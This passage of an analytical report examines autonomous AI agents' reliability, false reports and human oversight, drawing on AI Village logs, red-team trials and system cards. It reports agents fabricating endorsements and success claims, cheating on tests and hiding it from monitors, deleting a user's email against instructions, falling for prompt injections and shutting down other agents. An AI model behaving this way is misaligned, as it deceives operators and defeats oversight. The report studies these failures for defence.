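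Another OpenClaw agent, which called itself Ember, commented on the first of Shambaugh's posts and later on the second. It said that it was an agent and that its operator had posted the comment for it. Ember responded to specific points, such as the invented quotations in Ars Technica. It said that it too could edit its own SOUL.md, and that its operator had included a requirement to ask before acting outside its own system.

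Ember's comment did most of what a participant should do, but it agreed with Shambaugh throughout, so it had no objection to answer. One reader replied that nobody was reading its "slop". Another answered that they had read it, knowing a language model had written it, and thought it was worth looking at.

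## Reliability: whether an agent does the same good work every time

Reliability is how consistently an agent does what it is able to do, across repeated attempts, changed conditions and time. Nobody knows how often the matplotlib agent would attack a volunteer if someone reran the episode, or how often most of the successes in field deployments would recur.

For an agent that works alone, reliability has several parts. *Consistency* means doing a task equally well each time under the same conditions. *Robustness* means still doing it well when conditions change, such as when the operator words an instruction differently or a website changes its date format. *Recovery* means noticing a mistake and correcting it before it affects later work. Reliability also includes stopping at the right time, and asking a person when needed instead of guessing.

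A capable agent can be weak in all of these. Suppose one agent writes a dull but accurate newsletter every week, and another writes mostly excellent issues but occasionally invents a news story. An operator who reads each issue before it goes out would probably choose the second agent, but an operator who doesn't would be safer with the first.

### At least once, or every time

Two standard measures of repeated attempts are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a pass@8 of nearly 100% and a pass^8 of 43%.

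Pass@k suits work that somebody selects from. An editor who asks for eight drafts and prints the best needs only one good one, provided the editor can tell which it is. Pass^k suits work that goes out at once, because subscribers receive the bad issues too. If each issue of a weekly newsletter has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance of half a year without a bad one is about 6%. To raise that to 90%, each issue would need a 99.6% chance. (The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors, but with whole issues in place of steps.)

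The 43% figure holds only if the agent is equally likely to fail at any task. Another agent might always succeed at nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth. Its average would also be 90%, and its pass^k would stay at 90% however many times it repeated each task. An ordinary benchmark would give both agents the same score, even though the second agent's operator could avoid its failures by doing the tenth kind of task by hand.

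### What repeated tests have found

The most thorough measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which the agent works in customer service for an airline. They kept only the 26 τ-bench tasks that other researchers had verified, because many of the rest contained errors.

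Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The final score is the average over all tasks. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until several readers pointed out the mistake.)

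Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for all 15 agents. These four show how differently the measures can behave:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Telling successes from failures | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The agent with 16.7% accuracy was fairly consistent because it failed most of the time. An agent with that accuracy can't score below about 0.44 for outcome consistency, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score zero. A high consistency score is therefore desirable only if accuracy is also high.

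Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

This conclusion depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and every agent scored at least 0.84 on robustness, leaving little room to improve. The more accurate agents were also more reliable. All six with accuracy above 65% scored at least 0.84 overall, and none of the other nine scored above 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate ones can fail in very different ways. Their argument seems right, though accuracy and reliability look less separate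 in the results than the conclusion suggests.

The results should also be read with caution because the researchers used one scaffold per benchmark and the newest models they tested are several releases old. Where they could, they set the models to minimize random variation, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool failed, for instance by trying again, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the task. The most sensitive agent kept only 76% of its original accuracy. An operator who rewords a newsletter agent's instructions without meaning to change anything could therefore get worse newsletters.

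Agents are also poor at knowing when to ask for help. Their confidence has become better *calibrated*, meaning that an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds closer to 80% of the time. But an operator who wants to check only the doubtful work needs an agent that is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. When one success and one failure were compared at random, the most accurate agent in the table was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so telling it to "ask if you're unsure" wouldn't help much.

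Reliability matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working alone. They also let users leave out the measures of whether an agent takes the same steps each time, since creative work may benefit from variety. By February, Gemini's radio station was too consistent, with nearly all its commentary following one template.

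### Easy questions

Newer models still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

In November 2026, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one answer right in every question family, but their average fell to 85.8% when the test required consistent success. The best model reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

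Independent errors are enough to explain the drop. If each answer has a 96% to 98% chance of being right, four independent answers will all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The error rate is probably lower on easy questions in general than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

These are single questions rather than agent tasks, but the results are relevant to agents that work through a screen. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An agent that misreads a screen may also misread the evidence that something has gone wrong.

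### The contact list that never existed

In a long run, an agent's mistakes can get into its notes, and from there into other agents' notes. One example comes from June 2025, when AI Village agents were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name.

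All four agents then searched for the list for four days, at two hours a day, and lost eight hours or more. They kept looking even though several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the Village's help desk.

AI Digest describes the list as a shared hallucination that spread through the agents' memories. Because the agents share a chat, each can copy one agent's claim into its own notes. The next day, every agent finds the list in its notes, possibly with no record of its source. The four sets of notes then seem to confirm one another, although they all repeat one agent's invention. A correction has to reach every copy, and it may look like a single claim contradicted by four records.

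Kozobarich reports another case in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had made up, then treated the staff's correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded them searching for the document and discussing it, but that didn't prove it existed. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent later wrote a history of the Village that presented the agents as having been right to trust their shared experience in this episode.

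Shared messages also spread useful information. When the agents competed to complete as many games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and others copied those choices and scored higher. Tekofsky reports that when AI Digest repeated the goal without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found. Isolating the agents would have prevented the four-day search, but it would also have removed this benefit.

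### Misclicks recorded as bugs

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes lasted much longer. In the summer 2025 merchandise competition, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures as system faults, so its notes led it to expect more of them. Tekofsky recounts that it eventually published a "plea for help" from a "trapped AI".

To recover from an error, an agent has to identify the cause correctly. If a button is broken, it makes sense to report it and do something else, but if the agent missed the button, it should aim again. Gemini missed the button but attributed the failure to the system, which ruled out aiming again, the only thing that would have worked.

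Gemini was still mistaking its own errors for bugs in December. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe how it once led the other agents through a week of documenting 26 supposed bugs. When Binksmith explained that most of the problems were the agents' own errors, Gemini wrote in its notes that its own mistakes had caused every problem on its list. It later repeated the pattern in a chess tournament, where it reported "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew on the last day.

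Gemini 3 Pro handled the same correction differently. It sensibly asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the volunteer couldn't, the agent recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and didn't mention Binksmith. The note's conclusion about the bugs was correct, but an agent reading it in a later session could not tell that the staff had been right and that the agent had doubted them.

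Kozobarich and Horwitz also watched Claude agents stop attempting tasks after the Gemini agents told them the system was broken. They call their account far from rigorous, and AI Digest didn't test whether the Claude agents would have continued without those messages. Still, it fits what happened with the contact list, where agents also trusted another agent's confident claim over what they could see for themselves.

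### Abandoned goals and early finishes

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 worked on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned goals. They could presumably have done more of the assigned work, so this was a failure of reliability more than of capability. Tekofsky thinks tendencies like this came to override explicit instructions over time. One possible reason is that a spreadsheet always has an obvious next step, such as adding another column, while a goal like reducing poverty doesn't.

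Agents can also lose sight of a goal by adding to it. Kozobarich describes a session in which agents brainstormed tasks that people could do for them in the physical world, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, and o3 had started on a flowchart. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but nobody could have carried out the final plan.

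Other agents stopped too early. After several sessions with technical problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. AI Digest eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Kozobarich thinks both problems arise because an open-ended goal gives agents no clear sign that they have finished, so they use their own.

### What changed in newer models

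Several of these faults had become less common by the end of 2025. Tekofsky reports that o3 had abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and had invented resources such as a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without the distress that Gemini 2.5 Pro had expressed. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only in December, so it had been in the Village for a few weeks at most, and some of o3's problems took months to become clear.

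Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined in March 2026, has a much longer record. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a November profile with a story written by another model, counts 197,111 computer actions. It describes the agent as hardworking and cooperative but prone to announcing success too early and repeating itself. When the goal was to beat games, the agent wrote a script to play a simple arithmetic game and claimed thousands of "completions". It also missed a launch day because it miscalculated how long to pause.

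The agent's assigned goal that autumn was to gain followers, first on Twitter and then on the social network delve.town. On 3 November, AI Digest asked it to stop posting on Twitter because its messages were repetitive. Two days later, with 63 followers on delve.town and two days left, the agent described the goal in its notes as "successfully achieved", although an open-ended goal such as "maximize your number of followers" can't be achieved ahead of time. It spent its last sessions standing by.

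Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the system as broken and stopped working, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a lot of work and overstated what it had accomplished. The newer model's behavior is probably an improvement, since an agent that keeps working gets some things done. But its overstatements are harder for an operator to notice than an agent that has stopped, because a steady output of posts and finished tasks looks like progress.

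The profile also includes a rough measure of how dependable the agent was. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed through on 90% of the 332 requests it received from other agents, though this doesn't measure how well it did the work. If its lapses were independent, it would follow through on eight requests in a row 43% of the time. One agent from each generation isn't enough to establish a trend, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

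### Text written by strangers

An agent that runs a newsletter reads comments, emails and web pages that anyone could have written. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so an agent that scores high on their measures could still be easy to misdirect.

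*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) reports a two-week trial in February in which 20 researchers interacted with six agents on a live chat server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and had email, storage and the ability to run commands. Some researchers made ordinary requests, while others tried to manipulate the agents through injected text, false identities or social pressure. The paper describes ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved well.

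One agent, Ash, behaved safely in some cases and unsafely in others. It recognised and refused more than a dozen different prompt injections, and it repeatedly declined to send email under a false name. But it also accepted an impostor as its owner and handed over control of its system. When someone added harmful instructions to a document Ash had helped write, Ash tried to shut down other agents and passed the document on. It also gave in to one researcher's emotional pressure after refusing at least 12 times.

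Ash's refusals are good evidence that it could recognise an attack, but weaker evidence that it always would. Even if the attempts were all alike and independent, 14 refusals in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so pass^k is the right measure of the agent's resistance. An agent that resists 99% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of giving in at least once in 100 attempts.

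Doug and Mira were two agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them and warned Mira, and they agreed on a more cautious policy without anyone telling them to. They also correctly rejected a message from someone impersonating their owner, but they were partly lucky, because their way of verifying it was circular. As with the contact list, agreement between the two agents was not independent evidence.

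Shapira expects better models to fix some of the failures, particularly those that come from misunderstanding who is in charge. Others depend on how the system is built. If an agent takes instructions from a document that a stranger can edit, the stranger can instruct the agent.

Zenity Labs tested far more agents, but with a much milder request. In early 2026, it published posts on Moltbook containing a harmless link and recorded which agents followed it. In less than a week, it counted visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, and some agents republished versions of the posts. In its preliminary tests, agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored posts that used simple prompt injection, and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam.

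Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same approach to spread harmful instructions. The test shows that strangers could get many agents to open a link, but opening links is a normal part of reading a forum. Some of those agents might have refused to reveal a password or delete a file. Zenity Labs rightly didn't test harmful instructions on other people's agents, so the share that would have followed them is unknown.

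## False reports: whether an agent's account of its work can be believed

When an agent works unattended for weeks, its operator often sees only the agent's summaries: the newsletter went out, the form works, 40 charities received an email. If a summary is false, the operator may stop worrying about work that nobody has done. The agent may rely on it too, because its summaries end up in its notes. Shapira reports that in the February 2026 trial of OpenClaw agents, agents several times announced that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

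The right fix for a false report depends on why it is false. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues) gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the code used to monitor it. The agent could be scheming or just confused, and scheming calls for a very different response than confusion does.

### Four kinds of false report

*An honest mistake* comes from misreading something. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 emailed the charity Heifer International about the AI Village's poverty-benefits screener, and Heifer politely declined. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025) quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it took the refusal as evidence that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the screener. The error appears in both its reasoning and its report, as one would expect of an honest mistake. Such mistakes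 can also make an agent look worse than it is. *The best lack all conviction* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 once misread Substack's interface and concluded that it had falsely reported a reply.

*An invented fact* has no source in anything the agent has read. While promoting the Village's word game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet quoted praise from teachers who didn't exist. Grok invented radio sponsors. To identify an invention, someone has to search the agent's transcript for a source and find none.

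Some false reports come from *placeholder data taken for real*. When OpenAI's o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. Such data is harmless at first, but the agent may later condense its notes, drop the remark that the data is fake, and then treat it as real. Tekofsky found that o3 did this far more than the Village's other agents, and the list of 93 contacts may have begun the same way. The best evidence that this happened would be an older version of the notes that still labels the data as made up.

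*A stated intention to fabricate* can appear in a model's reasoning before it makes a false report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a case from the company's internal use. According to an automated monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol decided to write in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, though the monitor's interpretation was that the model knew it hadn't. When challenged, the model found that its script had filled in the expected answer.

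### About 300 emails

The misread refusal from Heifer had large consequences. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send charities and games journalists about 300 emails promoting the screener and the word game. Most contained false claims, and the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest's machine-written account of the screener project lists no replies, but Tekofsky found two, both rejections from Heifer.

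The agents exaggerated the claim further as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually described Heifer as "deploying globally". Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it correctly, but it used Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof", which was in its notes along with the rejection.

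One honest mistake can't explain all this, since a refusal is no basis for claiming a global deployment. The emails about the word game also contained false claims, and those didn't stem from such a mistake. Most of the agents were accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the puzzle. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up player numbers, its reasoning read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

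That line shows what the figures were for, but not whether the agent had registered that it had none. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for, so nobody has to prove intent. One sign of selection is that the errors mostly favour the agent, because an agent making honest mistakes should sometimes report too few users as well as too many. If both were equally likely, 20 independent mistakes would all favour the agent only about once in a million times. The Village's errors look heavily one-sided, but many of them repeat the same claim about Heifer, so they aren't independent.

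Tekofsky tentatively calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village because its outreach emails were truthful. But it sent only seven, and several Claude agents were also accurate in their first few emails. GPT-5 also sent seven, some of which contained made-up endorsements.

The agents exaggerated their own work in much the same way. When AI Digest had them design and take a benchmark, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 tests but had done only a fraction of them. It often wrote a description of a document instead of the document, or built a page whose functions didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests.

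### The search for stated intent

When Tekofsky published these findings in November 2025, she had not noticed any Village agent stating an intention to lie and then doing so. The false claims prompted AI Digest to search more systematically, through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that AI Digest had found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did. For example, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they never took.

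That is about one case per 1,700 summaries, but it isn't the share of the agents' reports that were false, because many summaries concern a click or a scroll, with nothing to report. The count also leaves out honest mistakes, forgotten placeholders and inventions the agent didn't announce, which seem to include the outreach emails.

Tekofsky doesn't explain how AI Digest searched the summaries or how many cases the search could have missed. People could estimate the number missed by reading a random sample of the summaries. At the reported rate, 1,000 summaries should contain about 0.6 cases on average, so finding three or more would suggest that the search had missed many. Even careful readers would miss some cases, because a summary can leave out a passing remark about using a plausible link.

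### What written reasoning shows about intent

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. If that reasoning contains a plan to fabricate and the agent carries it out, the fabrication is unlikely to be the result of confusion. But the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the agent is honest.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with broken tools or impossible coding tasks. The model's reasoning often noted that the tools weren't available, and sometimes included a plan to disclose this, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases, and a search like the Village's would miss them too. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote outright that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

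An agent's internal activity may also show signs of concealment that its text does not. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which researchers found internal activity associated with concealment during some forbidden actions, even though the model's written reasoning contained no sign of it.

Asking an agent to explain a false report doesn't settle why it made the report. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic study reveals AIs can’t reliably explain their own thoughts*, reports that when Anthropic researchers planted ideas in models' internal activity, the best models noticed only about 20% of the time. Noticing a planted idea differs from explaining a false report, but the result is a reason to distrust an agent's explanation of itself. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a more basic difficulty, which is that researchers don't have enough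 examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a deception detector.

A better test would be to delete "social proof" from Opus 4.1's notes, change nothing else, and rerun the episode. If Opus 4.1 stopped making claims about Heifer, the shared error would be the likely cause. If it invented another partner instead, the goal of promoting the tool would be a better explanation.

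### Whether newer models do it less

The clearest series of measurements comes from OpenAI's models in 2026. The first row of the table is from a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, as summarised in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The other rows are from OpenAI's own tests, reported in the GPT-5.6 card and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Newer model and predecessor | Test | Change in false reports |
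|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | Up from 7% to 29% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Misrepresenting finished work in simulated ChatGPT conversations | Down about 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Misleading final reports on coding tasks | Down to a quarter |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not admitting that the search tool was unavailable | Down to a tenth |

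False reports rose in the spring and then fell, though the tests are too different to combine into one trend. The 30% drop is the least certain result. It comes from a simulation in which OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in old conversations and a second model label the replies. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is more than the drop, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of the error.

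The improvement in GPT-6 Astra is large enough to take seriously, but the rates don't show how often the model misleads people in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it. Outsiders also have trouble assessing some of OpenAI's tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complain that the card doesn't give the number of questions in a related test of hallucinations.

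More serious misconduct, however, was far more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol did something that a user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks. This category includes fabricated research results and unauthorised uploads and deletions. OpenAI usually rates ordinary overclaiming as less severe. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model also tried to hide its cheating in METR's independent tests.

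OpenAI found about 53% fewer serious cases with GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI identifies these cases by monitoring the model's reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. This matters less for the coding and search tests, which are based on the model's final message to the user.

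Anthropic also reported large reductions in misleading claims by Claude Mythos Preview about its own actions (*Section 4a*). But in autumn 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still announcing successes prematurely in the Village. False reports have probably become less common in the newest models, but none of these tests covers an agent that has spent months running a publication.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

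The easiest way to check an agent's account is to ask whether it is sure, but this works poorly. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the harder the model tried to persuade them.

*Checking the product* works much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up an Instagram page for its shop. A fan then wrote to tell it that none of this had happened. An operator who can't check everything can check a random sample. Inspecting the work behind 20 randomly chosen reports gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false report if 5% of the agent's reports are false, but only an 18% chance if 1% are.

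Automated checks can inspect everything, but they can be wrong too. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that, in a run of 100 Google DeepMind agents, a flaw in the grader allowed 34 problems to be recorded as solved.

*A second agent as critic* helps if it examines the evidence. The critic in the Remote Labor Index opened the files, and it improved the results. In the Village, o3 once announced, without looking at the votes, that a vote on its own leadership had gone in its favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. Nobody checked the claims about Heifer, although Opus 4.1 had a rejection in its inbox.

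Critics can also miss things or raise false alarms. In March 2026, AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* described a game in which some agents secretly sabotaged the group's work and the rest tried to catch them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the others, each on its second attempt. DeepSeek became so suspicious that AI Village called it "entirely paranoid".

Developers can build a critic into the model. Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* describes work by Florian Dietz and collaborators, who trained a second "honest persona" to review a model's reasoning after it had answered. On an Anthropic benchmark, the persona detected 96% of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), while standard testing detected none. Operators who only rent access to a model generally can't add such a persona.

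Links to proof let the operator check a claim quickly, but somebody has to open them, since some of the 64 fabrications were fake web addresses. *How do you keep agents from lying?* describes a stricter system, in which an agent can record a success only with a signed receipt from a server. The grader checks that the receipt is valid, comes from the right round and hasn't been used for another success. All 53 recorded successes passed these checks. Agents could still make false claims, but these had no receipts and so didn't count. A mail service's receipt could show that 500 newsletter emails had been sent, but not that the articles in them were true.

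*Logs that the agent can't edit* protect the record of its work. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog recalls that Village agents cheated at a hacking challenge by setting its tasks to "completed". A separate log of their actions would show that they had changed the status without solving the problems.

Logs become harder to use as agents do more. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), these records were still missing a small part of the agents' activity. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis, and it warns that this help was often unreliable.

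## Oversight: who can see, stop and answer for an agent

Logs help only if somebody reads them and can act on what they find. Oversight means seeing what an agent does, stopping it when necessary, and answering for the results. The operator is responsible for most of this, but the developer, the sites an agent uses and the law also have a part.

### Six forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does | Main cost |
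|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Allows or refuses each step | Has to be present for the whole run |
| Watching and interrupting | Steps in when something goes wrong | Attention, plus any damage done before they react |
| Limits on accounts and spending | Decides beforehand what the agent can reach | The agent gets stuck on legitimate work |
| Review before publication | Reads each piece and releases it | Delay, and more reading as output grows |
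| Checks afterwards | Inspects some of what has gone out | Mistakes have already reached people |
| A named person who answers for the agent | Takes complaints and puts things right | Blame for work they may not have seen |

Approving every action an agent takes can take longer than doing the work yourself. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take 2.65 hours, while the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. At five seconds each, the approvals would take only 27 minutes, but the person could hardly be reading what they approve.

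Reviewing a weekly newsletter before publication takes little time, but reviewing a radio station's output takes more. Gemini filled 96 hours of airtime in its first four days, and a person listening for eight hours a day would have needed 12 days to check it.

Limits work best when software enforces them. A prepaid card with $100 on it caps an agent's spending whatever the model does, but an instruction works only if it is still in the model's prompt and the model follows it. Willison (2026) quotes Summer Yue, an AI researcher, who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the scaffold condensed the agent's context and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting her email and continued while she sent it four increasingly desperate messages from her phone,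 so she had to run to her computer to stop it.

Yue had required the agent to get her approval and was watching it, but both safeguards depended on the model reading and following her instructions. A switch that shuts down the program works even if the model fails to follow instructions.

A spending cap also protects only the operator. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen 3.8 had a $300 budget and sent strangers invoices for $12,431.

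Naming a responsible person is easy until something goes wrong. The operator of the matplotlib agent stayed silent for about six days after the attack and then came forward only anonymously. Until then, the target didn't know whom to ask to take the post down. A misleading name can also send complaints to the wrong place. The AI Village signed its thank-you emails with the model's name, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the emails.

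### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows which of these forms people choose. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents, which Anthropic could examine only one at a time because it can't reliably link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data, and the researchers couldn't read it themselves.

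The study measures how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

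The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. But a 50% chance of success is a weak reason to leave an agent unsupervised. Figures from Anthropic's own staff support the inference better. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

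By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

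That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. The two averages also don't show whether the same people approve everything and interrupt often, so some users could be watching closely while others have stopped looking.

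Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were to ask for approval. An agent that stops at the right moments needs much less watching, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be choosing the right moments. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures, which is a reason to take this warning seriously.

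Of the tool calls made by customers' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 318 tool calls would include two or three irreversible actions. Checking and approving only those actions, at 30 seconds each, would take little more than a minute.

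The study covers one company's models over a few months ending in early 2026. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and it couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### Does this carry over to publishing?

Anthropic doubts that other fields will move away from step-by-step approval as quickly as software development. People can test software, compare versions and review it before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects the change to be slower or to look different.

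Letting an agent work and stepping in later makes sense only if mistakes can still be undone by the time somebody notices them. Drafting an article is fairly similar to writing code in this respect. An editor can let the agent run for an hour and throw away the result, because nothing has left the computer. But an email can't be stopped once it has been sent. An operator can edit or delete a published web page, but readers may already have copied it.

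The interruption figures also come from interactive sessions, in which a person has started the work and may still be at the keyboard. A newsletter agent on a timer may publish at three in the morning. Routine system checks during an agent's heartbeat were among the most autonomous activities in Anthropic's sample, scoring 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Publishing could be just as unattended and carry far more risk.

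One compromise is to let the agent draft freely but require approval before it publishes or sends anything. This is easy if the agent sends email through a dedicated tool, because the scaffold can hold each message until someone approves it. It is harder with computer use, because the agent sends an email by clicking at certain coordinates, and the scaffold has no simple way to distinguish that click from any other. The operator can instead limit what the agent's account is allowed to do. In the publishing software WordPress, for example, a user with the "contributor" role can write posts but not publish them.

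Anthropic opposes laws or rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the arithmetic for 318 tool calls supports it. The argument is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few actions that can't be undone.

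### Should a person approve messages to strangers?

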